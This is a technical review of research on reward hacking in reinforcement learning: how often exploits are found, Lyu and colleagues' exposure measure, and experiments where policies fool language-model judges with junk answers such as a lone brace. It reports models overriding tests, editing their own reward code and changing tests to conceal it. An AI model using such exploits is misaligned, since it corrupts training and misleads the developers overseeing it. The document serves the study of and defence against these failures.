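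Whether people report what they notice depends on habit and incentive. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers had mostly passed on their stories by word of mouth, and had treated the behaviour as an obstacle rather than a finding. A team that fixes a faulty reward and restarts the run leaves no public trace unless it writes about the problem, as General Reasoning did. Krakovna's list received a number of new submissions after a burst of publicity. It grew because more people knew about it, so its growth is a poor guide to whether agents were exploiting more rewards.

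### The missing denominator

A single well-documented entry proves that an optimizer can find and exploit a certain kind of flaw. Lists of such flaws are useful to anyone designing a reward. Zarov and colleagues saw how high a constant answer could score, and they recommend checking that constant, empty and do-nothing submissions all score about zero. A designer can do this before training anything.

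A catalogue can't show how often hackable environments are exploited, because it leaves out those in which nothing happened or nobody noticed. Suppose a world has 900 hackable environments, each with a 1% chance that an optimizer finds the loophole and that the case is then noticed and reported. The expected number of catalogue entries is 9 (900 × 0.01). A world with only 10 hackable environments, each with a 90% chance, has the same expected number (10 × 0.9). The two catalogues could be the same length even though the first world has ninety times as many hackable environments.

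Even the number of *exploited* loopholes remains unknown. In the larger world, which has 900 loopholes, agents might exploit 10% of them, and people might notice a fifth of those 90 and report half of the 18 they notice, which gives 9 entries. Agents might instead exploit only 1%, with people noticing and reporting all 9, which also gives 9 entries.

A second catalogue could in principle show which world is real. If another group compiled a list independently and with the same chances, the two lists would share about eight entries in the small world (10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1) and usually none in the large one (900 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.09). Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many were caught both times.

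Real catalogues do not meet the conditions for estimating the total number of loopholes from the overlap between lists. Krakovna's list incorporated earlier ones, and people who submit cases have often read the existing entries, so neither agreement nor disagreement between lists is independent evidence. Loopholes also differ greatly in how easy they are to find. Two separate groups might both record the same few obvious cases and miss hundreds of obscure ones, which would make the estimate much too low.

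This limits what a designer can learn from not finding a proxy in a catalogue. Suppose each imaginary world contains 1,000 environments, nine of them listed. Of the 991 unlisted environments, 891 (about 90%) are hackable in the large world, but only one is in the small world. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable when policies can act at random, so the real number of hackable environments is much closer to the large world's. The theorem doesn't establish how many of them training would ever exploit.

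## Exploration: whether training ever tries the exploit

Training can directly reinforce an exploit only after the policy tries it. The chance that this happens during a run depends on how likely the policy is to try the exploit in any one output and how many outputs it produces.

### How many tries it takes

An exploit's propensity, p, is the share of the policy's outputs that attempt it. If p stays constant and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in N outputs is

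1 − (1 − p)^N

If each output tries the exploit with probability p, then all N outputs avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. About 3/p outputs give a 95% chance of at least one attempt. The table shows this chance for a run of 76,800 outputs, the length Lyu and colleagues used, and for two longer runs.

| Propensity | 76,800 outputs | 1 million outputs | 100 million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | almost certain | almost certain |
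| 1 in a million | 7.4% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.08% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000008% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

An exploit can be as rare as those in the last row without being especially complicated. Suppose it takes 20 moves in an exact order, and the agent picks each move at random from four options. The agent will find the right sequence about once in 4^20 tries, or roughly 10^12. If each correct move instead brought its own reward, and training fixed that move in place before the agent tried the next, the agent would need about four tries per move, or 80 in total. Random exploration can therefore work well for a long exploit if the agent is rewarded along the way, but it is hopeless if the only reward comes at the end.

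A language model doesn't choose its tokens uniformly, so a long exploit need not be improbable. If an exploit takes 20 tokens and each has a 90% chance of following the ones before it, a model that starts the exploit will complete it about 12% of the time. The exploit may be rare only because it begins with an unlikely decision, such as editing the test file. Anything that makes this decision more likely also makes the exploit more likely.

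The formula is only a rough guide to a real run, because propensity varies between prompts and changes during training. Propensity also depends on how the developers sample outputs. A common setting called top-p restricts the model to its most likely tokens at each step. At 0.95, the model chooses only among the top tokens that together account for 95% of the probability, so a token with a one-in-10,000 chance will usually be excluded. Lyu and colleagues set top-p to 1.0, which excludes nothing. A policy can also restrict its own exploration by consistently avoiding some behaviour during training.

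A model may not learn an exploit even when the exploit appears during training. Before training, Lyu and colleagues' model gave junk answers in 19 of 174,760 outputs, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, a run of 76,800 outputs should contain about eight junk answers, and the chance of at least one is 99.98%. Their run with this model produced five, but the model did not learn the exploit.

### A bug in Q*bert

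In the Atari game Q*bert, the player scores points by jumping between platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it. In each round they made 798 copies of the current network and added random noise to each copy's roughly 1.7 million parameters. Every copy played one game, and a weighted average of the 50 best became the next network.

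In one of their three training runs, the agent found a bug in the game. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in what looked like a random pattern. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game didn't move on to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit.

The trained network could not trigger the bug reliably. When the researchers varied the starting conditions slightly, 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score. It still averaged 263,242 points, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the networks from the other two runs. At a checkpoint within the first two hours of the ten-hour runs, none of the three had averaged more than 8,000.

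The way an evolution strategy explores may have helped it find the exploit. It adds noise to the network's parameters, which changes a copy's behaviour for a whole game. Each copy always took the action its network rated highest, so a copy that favoured an odd action would take it consistently. An agent that explores by adding randomness to each action would have to repeat the same odd choices by chance.

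The averaging step also limits how much a lucky discovery counts. It weights copies only by the rank of their scores, so the best copy gets about 8% of the total weight whether it wins by one point or a million. A single lucky game could therefore move the next network towards exploiting the bug, but other copies probably had to find the bug too before the network exploited it regularly.

The experiment can't establish that parameter noise was responsible. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained three networks with a related evolution strategy, which adds noise to the parameters in much the same way. The best of these averaged only 12,775 points, so evidently none of them found the bug. One success in three runs and none in another three is too little evidence to compare the methods or estimate how often either would find the bug.

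### Surfing on boxes

Agents can also discover an exploit gradually, by first learning behaviours that it builds on. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned a reward of 1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but the reward did not depend directly on using either. New strategies appeared one after another:

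| Total episodes, approximately | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

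The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage. Riding a box, which they called box surfing, relied on a flaw in the simulation. An agent could push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. A seeker could bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grip it and travel to the shelter. Other agents exploited different flaws, and some hiders fled the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

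The flaw was present from the first episode, but a seeker that had learned nothing would have had to perform the entire sequence by chance. The agents explored simply by sampling actions from their current policy, which their training method, proximal policy optimization, then adjusted. Competition kept changing which actions were worth repeating. All the agents shared one network, which had already learned to move boxes and climb ramps by the time surfing appeared. Each skill had earned reward on its own, as in the example where every correct move earns a reward. Agents with separate networks also went through every stage but needed more experience.

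The scale of the training mattered too. With a quarter or less of the standard batch size, training never got as far as the locked ramps. When Baker and colleagues varied the starting layouts less, fewer of the stages emerged. Even with 380 million attempts, a purely random search would have had only about a 0.04% chance of finding a sequence that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring on each attempt.

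Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for winning. When only the positions of the boxes counted as unfamiliar, the agents moved the boxes a lot. When rotation and speed counted as well, they moved the boxes much less, presumably because almost anything they did was now new. The effect of a novelty bonus therefore depended on what the designers counted as new. The comparison measured how much agents handled objects, but did not test whether such a bonus would lead to exploits such as box surfing.

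### Bringing an exploit within reach

Training a language model on easier kinds of gaming can make it more likely to try a harder exploit. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for increasingly serious forms of gaming. In early tasks it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its own reward, without training it on this last task. It edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparable model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials.

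The rate of 45 in 32,768 is about one in 730, so a run of 76,800 outputs would contain about 105 attempts. The comparison model made no attempts in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below about three in 100,000, which would produce at most two or three attempts in a run of the same length. The curriculum therefore made the model at least 40 times more likely to try this exploit. The experiment used an older model and artificial tasks, and it measured only how often the model tried the exploit, not whether further training would have made it common.

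Fine-tuning on examples can raise propensity more directly. In *Countdown-Code*, six of eight models did not learn to exploit the editable test files through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a valid answer, for example by rewriting the test to always return "True". The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, so these hacks stayed in. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

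After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Most of them learned to exploit the loophole within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The two most affected reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training, although one 8-billion-parameter model stayed near zero. Each step used a batch size of 32 with eight outputs per prompt, so a model that cheated in only 1% of its outputs would have tried the exploit two or three times per step. Cheating that rare would be hard to notice in a test beforehand, but training would have regular opportunities to reinforce it.

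A control experiment supports this explanation. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning on the model that had been most susceptible. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The example hacks also influenced which exploit a model used. When they were left in the data, this model overrode the test, as o4-mini had. The model that changed the target number had learned to cheat without any examples.

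In another experiment they fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three small models began cheating later with 5% than with the higher shares. One model eventually cheated about 80% of the time whatever the share, so more hacks made it cheat sooner but not more often in the end. Another levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks and at around 50% with more. This second model had cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning mostly on honest solutions may also reduce hacking.

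A model can also learn about an exploit from a description instead of discovering it unaided. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) either gave the model hints about the available hacks in the prompt or trained it further on synthetic documents about reward hacking before reinforcement learning began. In one version, these documents made up only 1% of the text. The models then practised on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to these hacks, and learned to use them. The study mainly examined the harmful behaviour that followed on unrelated tasks.

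In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The model then practised on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by detecting the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The original model, which relied on hints in its prompt, learned to hack more slowly and less reliably, but the runs that did learn also ended with hacking rates near 100%.

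Two features of this experiment made it unusually favourable to exploitation. Correct programs would normally fail the incorrect tests, so hacks had little competition from honest work. The documents also both explained hacking and approved of it, and Jose and Stastny suggest that both helped. Knowing how an exploit works lets the model attempt it, but whether it does so also depends on its inclination. The experiment doesn't measure the effects of knowledge and inclination separately.

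### Whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour

In the experiments with examples and documents, much of the relevant change happened before reinforcement learning began. This bears on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mostly makes them use existing ones more often.

The case for the second view comes largely from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about nine percentage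 points more of the set before reinforcement learning than after.

A single training run shows the same pattern. The model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Reinforcement learning had made some solutions much more likely and others so unlikely that they no longer turned up. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers checked 25 very difficult problems that one model had solved before training and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

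Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve even when it was allowed many attempts. This fits the results from *Countdown-Code*, in which a stronger model's solutions introduced a way of cheating that reinforcement learning then made common.

Other researchers argue that longer or better-organized training can take a model beyond its original abilities. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the original model had failed in every sampled attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can have the same effect. Yue and colleagues left this possibility open, and did not test whether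 much larger training runs would change their result. When they increased the number of outputs per prompt from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better on pass@k, but the original model still overtook it.

The two sides disagree partly because whether a solution is "new" depends on how many attempts the original model gets. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution, so they use numbers that a researcher could realistically sample, such as 128 or 1,024. By this standard, a solution that the original model would produce once in a million attempts counts as absent, but it could become common if training happened to sample and reward it.

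*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the number of samples needed for learning grows as success becomes rarer. It builds on a guarantee in which that number is inversely proportional to the chance that the starting policy earns an unusually high reward, so a chance ten times smaller requires ten times as many samples. The theory excludes problems that the starting policy cannot solve, so it doesn't settle the dispute. But it suggests why a small increase in propensity before training can greatly reduce the sampling needed later.

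If reinforcement learning mostly reweights existing behaviour, a developer could in principle list the likely exploits by sampling from the starting policy. This would take many samples, because pass@k figures understate how likely training is to find a rare exploit. An honest solution usually works for only one problem, so only attempts at that problem can find it, whereas an exploit such as a lone brace works on many problems and could turn up in any output of the run. An exploit with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each output has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts at a single problem, but a 99.95% chance of appearing somewhere in a run of 76,800 outputs.

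The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed could also make exploits harder to find late in training. As a policy settles on a few ways of answering, its other outputs become rarer, perhaps including exploits it has not yet tried. Yue and colleagues measured this for correct solutions rather than exploits, so the effect on exploits is uncertain.

If longer training does create new behaviour, sampling from the starting policy can miss exploits that only become possible later. Untrained agents would not have box surfed in any practical number of games, and box surfing would still have been very unlikely after 25 million episodes. To find such an exploit early, a developer would have to sample again as training progressed, particularly after the agent had learned a skill the exploit depended on.

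## How often an exploit is tried and how often it pays

Sampling from a policy shows which exploits it tries, but training reinforces only those that the verifier also rewards. Testing the verifier alone is also not enough, because it doesn't show which flaws a policy will find. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained policies against two language-model judges of mathematics, and a policy exploited the more accurate one.

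### The better judge failed

Huang and colleagues compared two judges. The first was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of sound judgments. They tested both on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, some of which were correct but oddly formatted. Fine-tuning raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers accepted from 49% to 62%.

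They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each judge, using GPT-4o as a stand-in for the true reward. With the original judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score. With the fine-tuned judge, the two diverged after about 450 steps, and GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. Most of the exploits were single symbols such as "{" or long strings of gibberish. In one example the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only a brace. In its written reasoning, the judge treated the brace as {0.3}, a set containing the right number, and accepted it.

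The original judge had similar flaws. Huang and colleagues submitted 13 kinds of junk answer to both judges on 471 problems. On average, the original judge accepted 12.3% of the junk answers and the fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8%. The original accepted gibberish on 20.8% of problems, about twice as often as the fine-tuned judge, yet the policy never learned to exploit the original judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to do so. That explanation is hard to accept for an answer that is just a single brace, which takes no skill to write and which the same starting policy learned to produce against the fine-tuned judge.

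### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues proposed that the first exploit to take hold depends on propensity multiplied by the acceptance rate, which is the share of attempts that the verifier wrongly rewards. Multiplying both by the number of outputs in a training step gives the exploit's exposure, which is the number of rewarded attempts to expect per step when training starts:

exposure = outputs per step × propensity × acceptance rate

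Suppose a run produces 256 outputs per step and the policy has two exploits available:

| | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Attempts per step | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 0.1% | 90% | 0.256 | 0.23 |
| Exploit B | 1% | 30% | 2.56 | 0.77 |

B earns more than three times as many rewards as A, even though the judge accepts A three times as often. Someone who tested only the judge would therefore worry more about A. If both rates stayed constant, B would collect 300 rewards after about 390 steps and A after about 1,300. Three hundred is a realistic number of rewards for a policy to need before it starts exploiting a flaw. When Lyu and colleagues built a deliberately lenient judge, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 rewarded attempts.

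### Thirty-six training runs

To test this, Lyu and colleagues took the 13 kinds of junk answer from Huang and colleagues and added a fourteenth, an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. They chose one string of each kind and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it. An average over similar strings can hide one that a judge accepts often. Huang and colleagues found that the judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted single symbols an average of 8.3% of the time across several symbols, while Lyu and colleagues found that it accepted one symbol, the brace, 69% of the time.

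Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never produced junk on its own, so even a judge that accepted all of it would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore raised the model's propensity by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by junk. They trained three versions, rotating the doses so that each kind of junk made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This varied the policy's propensity to produce a given string without changing a judge's acceptance rate for it.

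There were 36 runs. Four judges were each used in six, one on hard problems and one on easy problems for each of the three versions of the model. Three more judges were used in nine runs in total, all on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls, in which the fine-tuning data contained no junk. The original model had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.

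An exploit took hold in 12 runs, all on hard problems, and in no control runs. The researchers had recorded every exposure before training, and in all 12 the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first.

| Score used to pick the first exploit | Correct, out of 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 2 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

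Acceptance rate did much better at a different task, separating the exploits that took hold from those that didn't. Lyu and colleagues paired every exploit that took hold in the first 24 runs with every one that did not. Exposure ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time, and acceptance rate did so 94% of the time. Ranking the less accurate judges as riskier was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer can therefore learn most of what they need to know about whether a judge has any dangerous flaw by testing the judge, though propensity matters more for predicting which flaw the policy will exploit first.

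These runs are not fully independent, because all 12 successes started from only three fine-tuned models. They also don't establish that a simple product is the right formula, because Lyu and colleagues found that the score still picked all 12 exploits when the logarithm of propensity had anywhere from about half to one and two-thirds the weight of the logarithm of acceptance rate.

The runs included both of Huang and colleagues' judges, this time with identical starting policies. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. This difference probably explains much of the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results, where the averages for single symbols, 29.5% and 23.6%, made the two judges look almost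 equally vulnerable. It doesn't explain why their policy never exploited the original judge with gibberish.

### Two exploits at a time

The main runs were very different from ordinary training, because a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained junk of 14 kinds. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more in which they planted only two exploits, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one exploit would take hold first and either acceptance rate or propensity predicted the other. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, with the exploit that took hold first listed first.

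| Exploits | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of expert authority; unsupported explanation | 2.13%; 0.59% | 61%; 90% | 3.33; 1.35 |
| Lone brace; "Thought process:" | 2.46%; 0.66% | 69%; 86% | 4.33; 1.46 |
| Unsupported explanation; fake system notice | 1.40%; 1.87% | 90%; 30% | 3.23; 1.43 |

The exploit with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs. Predictions based on acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in the four runs that used the first two pairs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the two runs that used the third pair. These runs are stronger evidence than the main ones because each had its own starting model and the researchers had committed to their predictions in advance.

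### How long it takes

If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold, doubling its exposure should halve the time it takes. Lyu and colleagues found almost exactly this. For the first exploits in the main runs, the best fit was

onset ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

where onset is the training step at which the exploit takes hold. An exposure of 2 gives an onset at about step 138, and an exposure of 4 at about step 68. The fit is loose, and its 90% range runs from roughly half the predicted step to twice that step. In the six two-exploit runs, every onset fell inside the range but came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

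The constants should not carry over to other training set-ups. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, but a much lower exposure was enough in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company, which sells AI training services, had a 1-billion-parameter model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Every story containing the word earned the reward, so the acceptance rate was 100% and only propensity varied between words.

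| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

With 128 outputs per step, "Tuesday" had an exposure of only 0.2, yet it appeared in 48% of stories by step 100. Lyu and colleagues' formula would have predicted its onset near step 1,500. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times as high, so each reward probably moved the policy much further.

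Onset also depended less steeply on exposure. "Forgotten" began 25 times as common as "copper" but became dominant only about four times as fast. This pattern would appear if a word's share grew by a constant factor each step, since a rare word would need only a few extra doublings to catch up. The measurements are rough, however. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so the three rarest words apparently turned up once, twice and three times in 640 stories. The words also differed in how naturally they fit the setting. The model could easily mention a copper key, but it had to change the kind of story it told to include "Tuesday".

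### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted junk answers 14.7% of the time on both hard and easy problems, but each accepted answer changed the policy by a different amount on hard problems than on easy ones.

Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a GRPO group of eight. The mean reward is then q, so a rewarded output lies 1 − q above it. The standard deviation, in the version that divides by seven, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the advantage of a rewarded output:

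advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A rewarded output gets an advantage of 1.81 when the acceptance rate is 21% and 0.70 when it is 64%. An accepted exploit therefore gets about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Most of that gap comes from subtracting the group mean, which leaves 0.79 on a hard prompt and 0.36 on an easy one, a ratio of 2.2. Dividing by the standard deviation adds the rest, so dropping this step would only slightly reduce the advantage of exploits on hard prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division because it weights prompts differently depending on their difficulty. Bay and Yearick show that the extra weight goes to very easy prompts as well as very hard ones.

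### Below-average exploits

The policy also pays for failed attempts. An exploit with acceptance rate f gets the positive advantage when the judge accepts it and a negative one when the judge rejects it. If q stays fixed, these average out to

average advantage = (f − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7)

An exploit gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the average output for the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO to natural selection for this reason. For the two imaginary exploits, the average advantage per attempt is:

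| | Hard prompts (q = 21%) | Easy prompts (q = 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit A, accepted 90% of the time | +1.58 | +0.51 |
| Exploit B, accepted 30% of the time | +0.21 | −0.66 |

B has the same exposure on easy and hard prompts, but training makes it rarer on easy ones. Training still makes A more common on easy prompts, at about a third of the rate on hard prompts.

B could also easily lose its lead on hard prompts. The policy tries B ten times as often as A, so B receives the larger total push, but only by about 30%. Once average acceptance passes 23%, A receives the larger push, and once it passes 30%, training starts to suppress B. Average acceptance rises as the policy gets better at doing the task honestly, and this could stop an exploit like B before the policy has collected the 300 rewards from it.

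Multiplying propensity by average advantage gives a refined score that takes this into account. In the first 24 main runs, the score separated the exploits that took hold from the rest slightly better than exposure did, ranking 99% of pairs correctly, compared with 97%. Most of the improvement came from easy problems, where some exploits had high exposure but never spread.

### Patching one exploit

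Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one kind of junk, as a developer might after discovering it. They chose runs in which, under the new rule, exposure and acceptance rate predicted different first exploits. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in three of the four runs, and acceptance rate in none. Something close to exploit B caused exposure's one wrong prediction.

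In two of the runs, the rule blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate. A different exploit had been the main threat, so it still took hold first. In a third run, the rule blocked the exploit that had originally taken hold first, and the one with the second-highest exposure took its place.

In the fourth run, the fake system notice ranked first by exposure. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of all the starting policy's outputs, so the notice earned little more than an average output. The notice never spread, and an exploit ranked third by exposure spread instead. The refined score correctly ranked the notice lower, but it still ranked the exploit that spread second rather than first.

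Blocking the exploit that had originally dominated delayed the first onset of exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Patching the most dangerous exploit gave little protection because so many others had been planted in the policy. A patch might help more in an ordinary policy with fewer exploits within reach.

### When a better-paid exploit takes over

Exposure measures how often the starting policy tries an exploit, so it predicts which exploit comes first but not whether another will later replace it. In three of the four runs that paired a common exploit with a rarer one that earned more reward, the rarer exploit later took over.

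The group average explains these takeovers. At the start of the run with the brace and "Thought process:", the judge accepted about 22% of all outputs, and it accepted both exploits far more often than that. The policy tried the brace more often, and it spread first. Once braces filled most of each group, average acceptance approached the brace's own rate of 69%, so the brace had little advantage left. "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, still beat the average and could keep spreading.

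An exploit with a higher acceptance rate can take over only if the policy still tries it. In all six runs where a second exploit took over, including the main and patched runs, the judge accepted it more often than the first. In the remaining run, the exploit with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the outputs, and the first exploit stayed dominant. A developer who stops a run early should therefore worry most about the exploit the policy tries most often, while in a longer run a rarer exploit with a higher acceptance rate may matter more.

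### Does difficulty always help exploits?

In seven of the 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect. The runs also lasted only 300 steps, so an exploit like A, which still gains slowly on easy problems, might take hold there with more training.

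Other work mostly agrees. Deng and colleagues found that showing a coding model easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. They suggest that when the hard problems come later, few correct answers compete with exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five larger models without training them and found that most hacked more often as tasks got harder. Advantages can't explain that result, since they only matter during training. Harder tasks may also directly make models more likely to try an exploit.

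Easy tasks did not protect against the exploit in Prime Intellect's experiments, where the model had to follow writing rules and the hidden word was "silver". The word came to dominate in 38 steps when the rules were almost impossible to satisfy, and in 47 steps when they were so easy that the model satisfied them from the start. It took longest, 77 steps, when the rules were moderately difficult and the model could steadily improve.

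The difference probably comes from how each exploit earned its reward. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a brace replaced a correct answer and could never outscore it. The word "silver" earned a bonus on top of the score for following the rules, so when every story followed them perfectly, only that word could make one story score higher than another. Easy prompts therefore protect against exploits that replace honest work, but not against those that earn a bonus on top of it.

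### Beyond planted exploits

Lyu and colleagues studied one small Qwen model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Most policies in this field are also Qwen models. Of the 58 studies of verifier errors reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), 46 trained a policy, and 44 of those used a Qwen model. The exploits planted in Lyu and colleagues' study were also ready-made strings, so the study gives little evidence of how long an unaided policy would take to discover one.

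An exploit can take hold even when researchers have not planted it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". The prompt had asked the policy to "give your thought process", which may have made that opening much more common from the start. Huang and colleagues had found that the same judge model accepted their 13 kinds of junk only 1.2% of the time on average. Their grading prompt may have differed. They also had not tested this opening, and a developer can calculate exposure only to exploits that somebody has thought to test.

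Two exploits with the same exposure can also fare differently, because exposure doesn't account for the other behavior that accompanies an exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any output containing a chosen three-token phrase. Phrases that were common at the start generally spread. Rare phrases spread only if they tended to appear in correct answers, because training then reinforced both together. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers became rarer, even though the verifier rewarded them every time. Lyu and colleagues' junk answers never accompanied a correct solution, so their runs could not reveal this effect.

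Some errors earn many rewards but share no single behaviour that training can reinforce. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs pass. The share of reward going to faulty programs did not grow in any of the three families of runs. One likely reason is that a bug that gets past one task's tests seldom helps with another task, whereas an exploit such as a brace can be used on every problem.

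Propensity can be hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 outputs from each starting policy for each set of problems. An exploit absent from all 4,000 could still have a propensity of up to 0.075%, which gives an exposure of at most 0.19. That was far too low to matter in their runs, but "Tuesday" spread from about that exposure in Prime Intellect's runs. For still rarer exploits, the research group EleutherAI has tried to estimate the probability indirectly, by sampling from a model that hacks more often and correcting for the difference. According to EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, this is difficult because a huge number of different texts can count as the same hack, so the samples may miss most of the ways a policy would produce it.

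## Random, persistent and one-sided errors in the proxy

A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in five may err at random, giving each wrong answer a 20% chance of passing every time it is checked, or persistently, always accepting the same fifth of wrong answers and always rejecting the rest. The overall error rate is the same, but a policy can learn to exploit only the persistent errors, by writing wrong answers that always pass.

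A verifier's error is random if it occurs by chance, independently for each output. It is persistent if the same wrong answer passes every time. Errors are one-sided if the verifier accepts some wrong answers but doesn't reject right ones. A weak set of software tests makes errors that are both persistent and one-sided, because the same faulty program passes on every run and correct programs pass too.

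### Why random errors average out

For rewards of 0 or 1, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a simple formula for the effect of random errors. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, then

average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

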